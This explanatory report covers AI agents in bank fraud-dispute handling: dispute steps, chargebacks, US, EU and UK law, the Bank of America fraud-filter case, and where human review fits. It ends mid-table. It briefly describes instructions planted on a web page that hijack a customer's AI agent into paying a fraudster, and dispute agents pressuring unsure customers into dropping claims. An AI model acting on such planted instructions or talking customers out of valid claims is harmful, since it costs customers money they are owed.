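# Human sign-off in AI agents that handle bank fraud disputes

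## How a disputed payment moves through a bank

A payment dispute is a customer's claim that a payment was fraudulent or wrong and that the bank should refund it. Handling these claims is an old and largely clerical part of banking. The card network Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. EY's *Why financial dispute management is a smart AI starting point for banks* puts the cost of processing a dispute at 9 to 10 US dollars, though EY sells projects in this area and takes the figure from another source.

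Banks have started to hand parts of this work to AI agents, systems built on a language model that talk to customers and act in the bank's software. An agent may take the report, look up the payment, file the dispute and sometimes pay a temporary refund. A bank employee, called the reviewer, still makes the final decision. How much the reviewer can prevent depends on when they enter the case and what has already happened.

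### One payment, from report to refund

A customer in the United States might open their bank's chat, point to a $140 debit card charge from an online shop and write, "I didn't make this payment." Four other parties are involved in the dispute. The customer's bank is called the issuer because it issued the card. The shop is the merchant, and its bank is the acquirer. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between the two banks.

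The bank first checks that it is talking to the account holder. Regulation E, the US rule on debit card and other electronic payments, limits what the bank can require in the customer's report. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a report counts even without an account number if the bank can identify the account.

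Next the bank has to decide whether the customer has raised a dispute. Under the CFPB's reading, a customer who only asks whether a payment went through, and alleges no error, has not. Someone who reports a lost card has raised one only if they also allege possible unauthorised use. A request for documents counts as a dispute unless the customer clearly wants a duplicate for tax or record-keeping. Chat messages are rarely this clear, so the bank has to use judgement before it opens a file.

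Then the bank sorts the claim. Visa has four categories (fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes), each divided into numbered conditions. Our customer's charge would go under condition 10.4, which covers fraud in payments where nobody presented a physical card. The condition determines what the bank must ask the customer and whether the payment is eligible for dispute, according to *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, documentation from the software supplier ServiceNow.

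If someone else may have the card number, the bank blocks the card. It can freeze the card temporarily, or cancel the number and send a new card.

Before filing a dispute, the bank may be able to show the customer the merchant's record of the order. Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) describes a service, Order Insight, through which participating merchants share these details with the issuer while the customer is still talking to the bank or using its app. Some customers then remember the order, and the case ends. Otherwise, the bank files the dispute with the network and tries to recover the money from the merchant's side.

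The customer may not have to wait for that. The bank can pay provisional credit, a temporary refund, while it investigates, and Regulation E sets out when it must. America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* stresses that the customer has "full use of the funds" during this time.

The investigation draws on the bank's own records and the merchant's response. The bank may ask the customer for a signed statement but, under the CFPB's reading, may not delay the investigation until it arrives. For payments where the bank has no agreement with the recipient, the CFPB suggests looking at the account's recent history and at the location of the payment or payee relative to the customer's home and usual shopping area. Weighing this sort of material is harder than gathering it, which an agent can do in seconds.

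Finally, the bank either makes the refund permanent or denies the claim and reverses any provisional credit. The CFPB lets a bank reverse the credit by notifying the customer and debiting the account five business days later. A denial also requires more paperwork than a refund. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, notes that the bank may report a confirmed error orally, but must put a finding of no error in writing and tell customers of their right to request the documents it used.

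### Four claims behind one sentence

A customer's statement that "I didn't make this payment" is a poor guide to what happened. In the simplest case, the statement is literally true because a thief got the card number and used it, which makes the payment unauthorised.

But the customer may have forgotten a free trial she signed up for in spring, and the shop has now started billing her. She did nothing on the day of the charge, so she doesn't think she made this payment either. This is a dispute with a merchant, so the bank needs to know what she agreed to and whether she cancelled. Freezing her card as if a thief had it doesn't resolve the dispute.

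A caller posing as the bank's security team may also have persuaded the customer to approve the charge by telling her that this would block it. She never meant to buy anything, and she may well use the same words to report it. This is an authorised scam payment, which a customer makes after being deceived. Visa reported in spring 2026 that scams had become the fastest-growing source of consumer harm, as criminals manipulate people into authorising payments themselves. Whether the bank owes her a refund depends heavily on the country's law and on exactly who carried out each step of the payment.

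Finally, the customer may have ordered and received the shoes but disputed the payment anyway. That is first-party fraud, a false dispute by the person who made the payment. Visa's *Chargebacks* mentions customers who deny a purchase they authorised and customers who falsely claim that the goods never came, so a false claim can look like either an unauthorised payment or a dispute with a merchant.

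Cardholders also dispute their own purchases by mistake. One common cause of a condition 10.4 dispute, according to Visa's *Other Fraud*, is a merchant name so unclear that the cardholder takes a real purchase for fraud. Mastercard's *First-party trust program* counts both such confusion and deliberate cheating as first-party fraud, which it says makes up 75% of the fraud that online businesses suffer. The figure therefore can't show how many customers lie, and it comes from a company promoting a product against first-party fraud.

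Chaira Mekkaoui, a payments consultant at Redbridge, argues that in first-party cases the issuer is judging the customer's intent rather than their identity. That seems right, and it is difficult for any automated process because the device and delivery address will look the same whether the customer forgot the purchase or is lying about it. The bank may refuse the refund in both cases, but it should not talk to the two customers in the same way.

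Mekkaoui also points to a newer complication, which arises when a customer's own AI shopping agent placed the order. The bank then has to ask whether the agent acted within the authority the customer gave it, and the networks' reason codes were not written to cover that question.

Follow-up questions are the obvious way to tell these claims apart, and there is some evidence that an agent helps. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions the customer over several turns, then classifies the case as Fraud, Scam, Dispute or Inconclusive. In tests on around 3,000 simulated customers, built from transcripts of past phone calls and old case data, the agent's classification accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% higher than that of the bank's existing automated phone menu, depending on the language model. When the bank's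 specialists tested the agent by hand, the gain was 16.0%.

These gains are relative to a phone menu, which is easy to improve on. The simulated customers repeat what real customers once told the bank, so the test measures whether good questions lead to the right team. It can't measure whether the customer was telling the truth, and none of the four classes is first-party fraud. The Inconclusive class may be the most useful part of the design, since it gives the agent a label for cases it can't classify.

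### The chargeback

The usual way to recover the money on a disputed card payment is a chargeback, in which the issuing bank reclaims it through the card network and the merchant may contest the claim. Only the issuer can start one. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) lays out the sequence:

1. The issuer returns the payment to the acquirer with a reason. Mastercard automatically credits the issuer and debits the acquirer.
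2. The acquirer accepts the loss or sends the payment back with documents, a step called second presentment. In that case Mastercard automatically moves the money back to the acquirer.
3. The issuer gives up or escalates, in some cases first through a stage called pre-arbitration. There an acquirer that stays silent for 30 days takes the loss.
4. In arbitration Mastercard rules on who pays. It can add filing fees and fees for technical violations to the disputed amount, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

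The acquirer usually passes the loss on to the merchant. Visa tells merchants that the acquirer deducts the amount of a valid dispute from the merchant's account and covers the loss itself only if that account is empty. So a filing affects the merchant well before the bank has decided whether it believes its own customer. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, however, describes a 72-hour window for settling the matter with the merchant before the chargeback goes ahead.

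For a long time, issuers handled their side of a dispute at their own discretion. According to Mekkaoui, they relied on the cardholder's word and their own fraud signals, and tended to refund. In the last few years, both card networks have replaced part of that discretion with data matching.

Visa's version, Compelling Evidence 3.0, took effect in April 2023 and applies to condition 10.4. The merchant must identify two earlier payments it received from the same customer. Both must normally have been made 120 to 365 days before the dispute, and neither may have an active fraud report or fraud dispute. The disputed payment must match both earlier payments on at least two of four data elements: user ID, IP address, shipping address, and device ID or fingerprint. At least one of the matching elements must be the IP address or the device ID or fingerprint.

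The shop in our example meets the test if it finds orders from five and eight months ago with the same login and IP address as the disputed order. It fails if only the login and shipping address match, presumably because a thief who has broken into a shop account would have both. According to RapidCents, a payments company, device ID and device fingerprint will no longer count as two separate elements for disputes processed from 24 October 2026.

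If the data pass, liability shifts back to the issuer. A merchant can prevent a dispute from being filed by supplying the data beforehand through Order Insight. If it supplies them after the filing, Visa's system validates the match and forwards it to the issuer. The issuer can then accept it, let the deadline lapse, or decline it and go to arbitration with evidence that disproves the match.

Mastercard's First-Party Trust program works similarly. The merchant sends one piece of device data, one piece of delivery data such as the shipping address, and a third item from either group or from a list of other identity details. According to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Prevention Knowledge Guide*, issuers could generally ignore such evidence before the program existed, but a chargeback for "No Cardholder Authorization" now fails if the merchant's data meet the requirements. Mastercard (2025) announced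 that it was extending the program from the United States to Canada, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific region.

The matching tests are good at linking a payment to a device and an address that the customer has used before, but they don't identify who placed the order. A teenager ordering on the family tablet would pass them easily. The tests also rely on data from the merchant, who gains if the match succeeds. Since October 2023, Visa has monitored what merchants submit, under a rule it set out in *Introduction of Monitoring Rule for Dispute Condition 10.4*.

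Disputes outside these fraud codes still require reading and judgment, for example about whether the goods were defective or the parcel reached the right address. Since October 2021, Visa has required issuers to address all the information an acquirer supplies to show that the cardholder received the goods or services, so a person or software has to read it.

### What an agent can do to the case

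The language model in an agent takes in text and produces text. It can access the account or move money only through tools, which are small programs that it can request by name. Read tools fetch records, such as the payment, the account history or the merchant's receipt. Write tools make changes, such as freezing a card, filing a dispute or posting a credit.

The software around the model is called the harness. It assembles the model's input, including the bank's policy, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness checks the request, runs or refuses it, and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces a reply to the customer or the harness stops the run. Two agents with the same model can carry very different risks if their harnesses offer different write tools.

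NatWest's agent is one of the more cautious. Its instructions contain the bank's policies, a separate model detects when the conversation should move to another channel (if the customer seems vulnerable, for instance), and filters check the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent produces a summary and a category, and Atreya and colleagues describe no tool that files a dispute or moves money.

An agent that handled the whole case would need a good deal more:

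| Step | Action in the bank's systems | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Compare the customer's answers with the record | Read |
| Sorting | Look up the payment and assign a claim type | Read, plus a label that staff can correct until filing |
| Blocking the card | Freeze it | Reversible change |
| Replacing the card | Cancel the number and issue a new one | Hard to undo |
| Filing | Send the dispute to the network | Hard to undo |
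| Provisional credit | Add money to the account | Reversible on paper |
| Investigation | Collect records and merchant documents | Read |
| Merchant's reply | Accept the loss or escalate | Hard to undo |
| Final decision to refund | Make the credit permanent | Hard to undo |
| Final decision to deny | Reverse the credit and close the claim | Reversible, at a cost to the customer |

Filing a dispute is only partly reversible, because the money can be returned but the dispute stays on the merchant's record. According to a Visa FAQ on ChargebackHelp's site (2022), if a merchant proves after the filing that the cardholder took part in the payment, Visa stops counting the fraud report against the merchant but keeps the dispute in the merchant's dispute ratio. Merchants have to keep such measures below the card networks' monitoring thresholds, so a careless filing counts against a merchant even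 if it did nothing wrong.

Regulation E gives the bank a clear procedure for taking back provisional credit, and on the ledger the reversal is one entry cancelling another. But if the customer has spent the money, the bank has an overdrawn account and a debt to collect. How reversible the credit is therefore depends on the customer's balance, which no tool setting controls.

A bank can easily correct a wrongful denial by paying the customer later, but by then the customer may have gone weeks without money for rent. If nobody filed the dispute in time, the bank pays with its own money. ServiceNow's documentation gives a deadline of 120 days for disputes under Visa's fraud conditions and 75 days for those under the authorization conditions it lists.

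The table also leaves out the conversation itself, which can end a claim without any write tool. Under the CFPB's reading, a customer who voluntarily withdraws a claim releases the bank from further duties, although they can usually raise it again within the original 60-day period. An agent resolves the case well if it shows the order details and the customer recognizes the purchase. But it has in effect denied the claim if it talks an unsure customer into saying the purchase was theirs, or mistakes a worried question for an idle one. No reviewer will see these failures unless the bank also samples conversations that ended without a dispute.

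### Three places for a signature

A bank can require human review at the filing, the provisional credit or the final decision. It could truthfully call any of these human sign-off, but the reviewer would be approving quite different things.

When a dispute is filed, the reviewer has the customer's story, the bank's records and perhaps some order data, but usually no answer from the merchant. The reviewer can confirm that the claim has the right code, that the payment is eligible and that the merchant hasn't already refunded it, but can't really confirm that the claim is true. Sign-off mostly protects the merchant from losing money on the basis of an agent's reading of a chat, and the bank from paying fees on a case it shouldn't have brought.

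Provisional credit is meant to give the customer money before the bank has established the facts. A reviewer who approves it is approving something close to a short loan, with a possible loss no larger than the disputed payment. Where the law requires the bank to pay, the reviewer can only check the amount and the account. Requiring sign-off at this stage can even do harm, because the customer goes without the money while the credit waits for approval.

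The reviewer has the whole file, including the merchant's evidence and the bank's own findings, only at the final decision. Putting that decision into effect is final authorization, which is what most people would take "a human decides" to mean. The CFPB allows a bank to make a final correction in the customer's favour without investigating, and on a 12-dollar charge that may be cheaper if processing costs 9 or 10 dollars. To deny the claim, the bank has to investigate and explain its decision. Human review of refunds therefore protects the bank's money, while review of denials is the customer's last protection inside the bank against an agent's mistake.

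A bank that requires a signature only at this last point has let the agent debit the merchant and credit the customer on its own. A matching rule may also have settled the chargeback before the reviewer sees the case, but the chargeback determines only which side of the card network bears the loss. The bank still has to decide whether its customer made the payment, and a reviewer who relies on the chargeback result could get this wrong. In the case of the teenager with the tablet, the matching data would suggest the wrong answer.

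## What the law fixes and what it leaves to the bank

The law regulates the bank's decision about its own customer more closely than any other part of a dispute, and no chargeback result can settle that decision. American, European and British rules fix how fast the bank must act, what it must tell the customer and who has to prove what. They contain far less about who or what makes the decision inside the bank.

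### The Regulation E calendar

The CFPB's rule, *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, gives a US bank ten business days from the customer's report to decide whether there was an error. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it pays provisional credit within those ten business days, but it owes no provisional credit if it decides before they end.

The 45-day limit becomes 90 days for payments started outside the United States, for debit card purchases at a point of sale, and for payments made within 30 days of the first deposit into an account. For payments in that 30-day period, the bank also gets 20 business days instead of ten before it must decide or pay provisional credit. The CFPB applies the longer limit to all debit card purchases from merchants, including mail and telephone orders, so an online order should qualify. A cash machine withdrawal doesn't count as a purchase,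 even if the machine is in a shop.

Suppose our customer reports the $140 charge on Tuesday 3 March 2026, from an account she has had for years:

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | She reports the charge, and the bank starts its investigation |
| Tuesday 17 March | Tenth business day: the merchant hasn't answered, so the bank credits $140 |
| Thursday 19 March | Last day to tell her the date and amount of the credit |
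| Tuesday 12 May | The bank concludes that she made the payment |
| Friday 15 May | Last day to report this; the bank sends its written explanation and gives notice of the debit |
| Friday 22 May | The bank takes back the $140 |
| Monday 1 June | Ninetieth day, the latest date for a decision |

By the time the bank takes the money back, she has had it for more than nine weeks. If the bank had found in her favour on 12 May, it would have had one business day to correct the error and three business days to tell her that the credit was final. The count mixes business days with calendar days, and ordinary software should calculate these dates. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested language models in a simulated bank, and they often got date rules wrong.

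Instead of giving five business days' notice, the bank could debit the account immediately, but it would then have to honour her cheques and preauthorised payments for five business days without charging her for the overdraft. It would only have to honour items it would have paid if the credit were still there.

A bank can skip provisional credit if it asks for written confirmation of an oral report and doesn't receive it within ten business days. But it must tell the customer about this requirement, and where to send the confirmation, during the original conversation. If an agent takes the report by phone and leaves this out, the bank probably can't rely on the exemption.

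The bank must follow these procedures only if the customer reports the error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Even after that, Regulation E limits her liability for unauthorised payments. If she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, she is liable for at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she waits longer, and she can lose more only through payments that were made after the 60 days and that an earlier report would have prevented. An agent that rejects a dispute just because the customer missed the deadline may therefore be denying her money that the bank owes.

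Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists requirements that bank examiners have criticised banks for adding, such as visiting a branch, filing a police report, supplying a notarised affidavit or trying to settle with the merchant first. An AI agent could easily introduce the last of these, because "Have you contacted the shop?" is a natural question in a conversation about a purchase. Asking the question is harmless, but requiring the customer to contact the shop before the bank will handle the dispute is a violation. A reviewer who sees only the finished file would have trouble telling whether the agent had asked or required it.

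A bank may also require customers to report errors at a particular phone number or address. It then needs reasonable procedures for referring customers there if they try to report another way. This would include a customer who mentions a strange payment to a chatbot built to answer questions about opening hours.

### Who has to prove what

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), the statute behind Regulation E, puts the burden of proof on the bank. If a claim about an unauthorised payment reaches court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she is liable for part of the loss within the Act's limits.

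EFTA also requires a bank to investigate in good faith and have a reasonable basis for believing that the account was correct before it concludes that no error occurred. The CFPB applied this standard to Bank of America in its *Consent Order* (2022). A court can triple the customer's damages if the bank failed to pay provisional credit on time and lacked either a good-faith investigation or a reasonable basis for its belief. It can also do so if the bank knowingly reached a conclusion that the evidence couldn't reasonably support.

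A US bank that finishes its investigation and still can't tell what happened therefore has weak grounds for denying the claim. An agent that has to choose between "valid" and "invalid" hides that uncertainty from the reviewer. It would be better for the agent to report what evidence there is that the customer authorised the payment, and to say when there is none.

The definition of an unauthorised payment decides most scam cases. Under EFTA, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority from her and she received no benefit. If a caller tricks the customer into reading out a security code and then uses it to move her money, the payment is unauthorised. If the caller persuades her to send the money herself, it is an authorised scam payment and Regulation E generally gives her no refund. The customer in the earlier example, who approved a charge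 that the caller had set up, falls somewhere between the two. The agent has to find out who typed what, and in which order, because the refund depends on it and a summary such as "customer was scammed" leaves it out.

### Credit cards, Europe and the United Kingdom

If our customer had used a credit card, Regulation Z would apply instead. She would have to send a written notice within 60 days of the statement. The bank would have 30 days to acknowledge it and two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve it. She would not get provisional credit because no money would have left her account. Instead, she could withhold the disputed amount, and the bank could not try to collect it or report it as overdue during the dispute. Her liability for unauthorised use would be at most $50, and the bank would again bear the burden of proof.

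Regulation Z also covers more kinds of complaint. Its billing errors include goods that the customer did not accept or that the merchant failed to deliver as agreed, and under the CFPB's interpretation the customer doesn't have to contact the merchant before reporting one. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include these problems. A debit card customer whose shoes never arrived therefore depends mostly on the card network's rules, while a credit card customer has a statutory procedure. An agent that uses one policy document for all "card disputes" could apply the credit card rules to a debit card customer, or the reverse.

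European law requires much faster refunds. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It may delay the refund to investigate only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The customer must report the payment without undue delay once she knows about it, and within 13 months at most. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

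The directive also limits how far the bank can rely on the matching data described earlier. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A match on device and address is stronger evidence than a record of card use alone, but a bank that treated it as conclusive would take a considerable legal risk.

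The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 work in much the same way, with £35 in place of €50. Since October 2024 the UK has also required banks to reimburse many victims of authorised scam payments. The duty covers transfers of up to £85,000 made through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large ones. It does not cover card payments. Banks normally have five business days to pay, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. They can refuse customers who took part in the fraud, and customers who were grossly negligent but not vulnerable.

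These deadlines affect whether a person can approve a refund before the bank pays it. An American reviewer may have weeks to consider a refund, while a British or European one may have a single working day. A European bank that sends every refund for approval needs enough reviewers to clear the queue daily, even after a large data breach. Otherwise it has to pay first and check afterwards. Reviewers' time is better spent on decisions to withhold refunds, since the bank needs written grounds for its suspicion anyway.

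### Does a person have to decide?

Regulation E does not require a human to sign off on dispute decisions. It places its duties on "the financial institution", and its procedures for resolving errors do not specify whether an employee or software investigates. A US bank could therefore let an AI agent make a final decision without breaking that rule, provided the investigation was reasonable and the notices were correct.

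EU law comes closer to requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

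A refusal to refund money that the bank may owe by law looks like a decision with legal effects, at least when the sum matters to the customer. A bank could argue that automation is necessary for the contract because it has only a day to act. That argument works quite well for paying refunds, which few customers will contest, but it is weaker for refusals because the bank has already chosen to take more time.

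The Court of Justice of the EU's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder to argue that any employee's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for details of her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

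The case concerned two companies and a loan, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent and a reviewer at one bank, but its reasoning carries over well. If reviewers accept nearly everything the agent proposes and have 30 seconds for each dispute, a court could reasonably conclude that the agent's proposal was the decision. European data protection authorities had already said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. A bank that relies on its reviewers to stay outside Article 22 should therefore be able to show how often they disagree with the agent and what happens when they do.

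The UK has since loosened its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now fully automate most of their significant decisions about people, provided they tell those people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. This could matter in disputes because a payment to a clinic or a church can reveal such information.

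The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and allows ministers to specify what counts as meaningful. So a British bank can let an agent deny a claim if a person will review the decision on request. This safeguard doesn't help customers who never object because they believe the bank's explanation or have given up.

The EU AI Act adds little here. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. That category expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and payment disputes do not appear elsewhere on the high-risk list. A bank that also used its dispute agent's findings to set credit limits could bring the agent under the high-risk rules. Either way, the bank generally has to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system.

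Access to human support is a separate matter from human sign-off. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. The regulation, which does not yet apply, would require payment companies to offer customers human support as well as chatbots. It would also make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance has let consumers ask for a person when a company explains a contract through an online tool. After the contract is signed, this right exists only "in justified cases".

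A bank could satisfy a duty to provide human support with a helpline whose staff explain decisions but can't change them. The human intervention that the GDPR requires is of little use unless the person can change the result, and it usually comes after the automated decision. None of these European or British rules requires a reviewer to approve every denial before it takes effect. Banks that require this approval mostly do so by choice, or to be sure of staying outside Article 22.

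### The Bank of America fraud filter

The best-documented case of automated denial involved a much simpler system than a language model. In 2020 Bank of America ran the prepaid cards that 12 US states used to pay unemployment benefits. Claims for these benefits surged when the pandemic began, and by that summer cardholders' reports of unauthorised payments had surged too.

Until late September 2020, the bank's investigation could include comparing the place of the transaction with the customer's home, checking cash machine cameras and contacting the customer. On 28 September, according to the CFPB order, the bank began running claims through a "Fraud Filter". If a claim met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that there had been no error and took none of the earlier steps. In most cases it also froze the account, so customers who reported a theft could lose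 access to their remaining benefits.

The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some honest claims. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021 it had denied about 188,000 claims based on the filter alone. Some customers went months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

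From September to December 2020, customers waited over an hour on average to reach the team that took claims. In California, customers with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity again through the state's employment department, which was answering and resolving 1% of its calls in August 2020. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

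The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took back the permanent refunds. The CFPB classed this as abusive, a separate violation from the unfair denials. This suggests that an agent's tool for reversing provisional credit should not be able to reverse a permanent refund.

On 14 July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. The same day the bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it another $125 million for unfair or deceptive practices and weak risk management (OCC, 2022). Both agencies ordered the bank to compensate customers. The harm to customers came to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

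The order now bars the bank from denying a claim or freezing an account on its unemployment benefit cards "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". The bank must also reasonably consider all information relevant to the claim, including its own records. The order does not require a human to make the decision. The violation was the failure to investigate, which would also have occurred if an employee had clicked "deny" whenever the filter flagged a claim.

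The law leaves room for an agent that gathers the records, reads the customer's account of events and weighs them against each other. Such an agent might investigate more thoroughly than an overworked employee. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as a reasonable investigation, and the bank would need to show what the agent had considered in each case. A fluent written explanation proves little by itself, because a language model can write one for a decision based on a single flag.

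### Cases since 2022

The bank still faces a class action over the filter. In August 2026 a federal judge in California largely refused to end the case before trial (Berg, 2026, *BofA Loses Bid To Exit COVID-Era Calif. Benefits Card MDL*). The claimants' lawyers, Altshuler Berzon, put the classes at more than 100,000 people in their statement *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*. The judge left for trial whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression" when it introduced the filter, and allowed the claimants to seek triple and punitive damages.

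Bank of America has a serious argument that many of the claims were false. In June 2026 it asked the court to break up the classes, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud had made a joint trial impossible (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026). But if honest and dishonest claimants are too hard to separate for a court to try their cases together, it is difficult to see how three indicators could have separated them. In January 2026 a judge in Nevada also let most claims in a similar suit go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program*, 2026).

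Other companies have paid for failures at different points in the process. JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct* describes the CFPB's allegations that another bank that ran unemployment cards gave customers no adequate way to verify their identity and failed to pay provisional credit during investigations. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered a payment app to refund between $75 million and $120 million. According to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, the app's terms had led customers to believe that their banks had to handle disputes that the app was legally required to investigate. An agent that sends customers to the wrong company would cause the same harm.

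In a smaller case, Comerica Bank and a contractor agreed to a $1.96 million settlement with California cardholders who said the companies had given "conflicting information" as the reason for denying their disputes. According to Claim Depot's *Comerica Bank $1.96M California Way2Go Card Settlement*, the companies deny wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the phrase was inadequate. Still, an agent could attach a phrase like that to thousands of denials.

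None of these cases was about a language model, and a federal regulator may not bring the next one. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter regulation, reports in *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) that the CFPB had dismissed or terminated 47 enforcement actions by July 2026 and had brought only one new case under its current leadership. But customers can sue under EFTA themselves, and the California litigation shows how expensive that can become for a bank that makes the same mistake 100,000 times.

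### What bank supervisors expect of agents

Bank supervisors can examine a system before it harms anyone. They usually do this using model-risk guidance, which describes how a bank should test, document and monitor its quantitative models. The three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026, and several commentators have reported that the new version leaves out AI agents.

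A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other AI models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, repeats the exclusion and adds that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

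The guidance also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Bank of America filter might have fallen under that exclusion, since the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes it as a simple set of flags. So the guidance covers a statistical fraud score but may not cover a checklist or a language model, though a bank can use either to deny a claim.

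The exclusion has limited practical effect. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. In the same footnote, they write that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. They also reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. EFTA, Regulation E and the laws against unfair practices apply regardless of the technology a bank uses.

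Banks lose a shared description of adequate testing for agents. They can still borrow ideas from the guidance, such as "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. British banks are in a similar position because, as Huyut points out, the UK supervisor's model-risk statement covers AI only insofar as banks use it in models generally.

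### When the customer's own agent made the payment

Banks have begun to write their own rules for payments made by customers' AI agents. The National Law Review reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab each confirmed in October 2026 that they block outside AI agents from acting inside customers' accounts. Wells Fargo allows them, but under terms effective from 24 November, customers use them at their own risk and the bank treats every payment an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

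Chase has added a similar term despite its block. From 1 January 2027, the term treats a customer who gives an AI agent access as authorising everything it does. The bank presumably can't rely on the block alone, because its systems can't distinguish the customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password.

These terms may change little for ordinary mistakes. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who gives someone her card or login and permission to make payments is liable for any payments that person makes, including those beyond the permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. A mother who gives her son her card details for one order is therefore liable for all three if he places three. This rule does not apply if he secretly copied the details.

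This is awkward to apply to software because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the customer gave her login to the company that runs the agent, or that she made the payment herself using the agent as a tool. Either way, she would probably bear the loss if she asked for one pair of shoes and the agent bought two.

A bank has a much weaker case for relying on its terms when a criminal is involved. A fraudster might steal the login from the company behind the agent, or plant instructions on a web page that cause the agent to send him money. The customer gave the fraudster nothing and received no benefit from the payment. EFTA does not allow a contract to waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank can't make an unauthorised payment authorised simply by defining it that way. The bank also can't make the customer pay more because she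 chose the agent carelessly, since under the official interpretation of Regulation E a customer's negligence doesn't increase her liability.

A bank could argue that the customer gave the agent actual authority to send any instruction, and that the agent was still using that authority when it was hijacked. This argument is stronger for credit cards, because the definition of unauthorised credit card use also excludes payments made with apparent authority, meaning authority that the customer's conduct led others to assume. In the EU, banks may not depart from the payment rules to the customer's disadvantage unless those rules allow it. US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to the National Law Review, but have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

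Until that happens, the bank's dispute agent needs to ask whether the customer had given an AI agent access, what she had told it to do, and whether she had since withdrawn permission. The National Law Review similarly advises that when a customer revokes access, staff should record the AI agent's name and provider, and the bank should be able to change her credentials. If the bank wrote the new terms into the dispute agent's policy as a rule that any payment from a customer's AI agent is authorised, it would be denying claims on a single indicator, whereas Bank of America used three.

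## What banks and suppliers let agents do now

Regulation E doesn't specify who or what has to decide a dispute, so banks and their software suppliers settle the question when they design their systems. An agent can have one of four degrees of authority. Each would treat the customer who disputes a $140 charge differently:

| Degree of authority | What the agent does with her claim | What staff still do |
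|---|---|---|
| Routes the case | Questions her and sends the case to the fraud team | Everything after that |
| Recommends an outcome | Reads the file and proposes a refund or a denial | Accept or reject the proposal |
| Acts within limits | Credits the $140 because the amount is below a set limit | Handle larger or riskier claims, and usually make the final decision |
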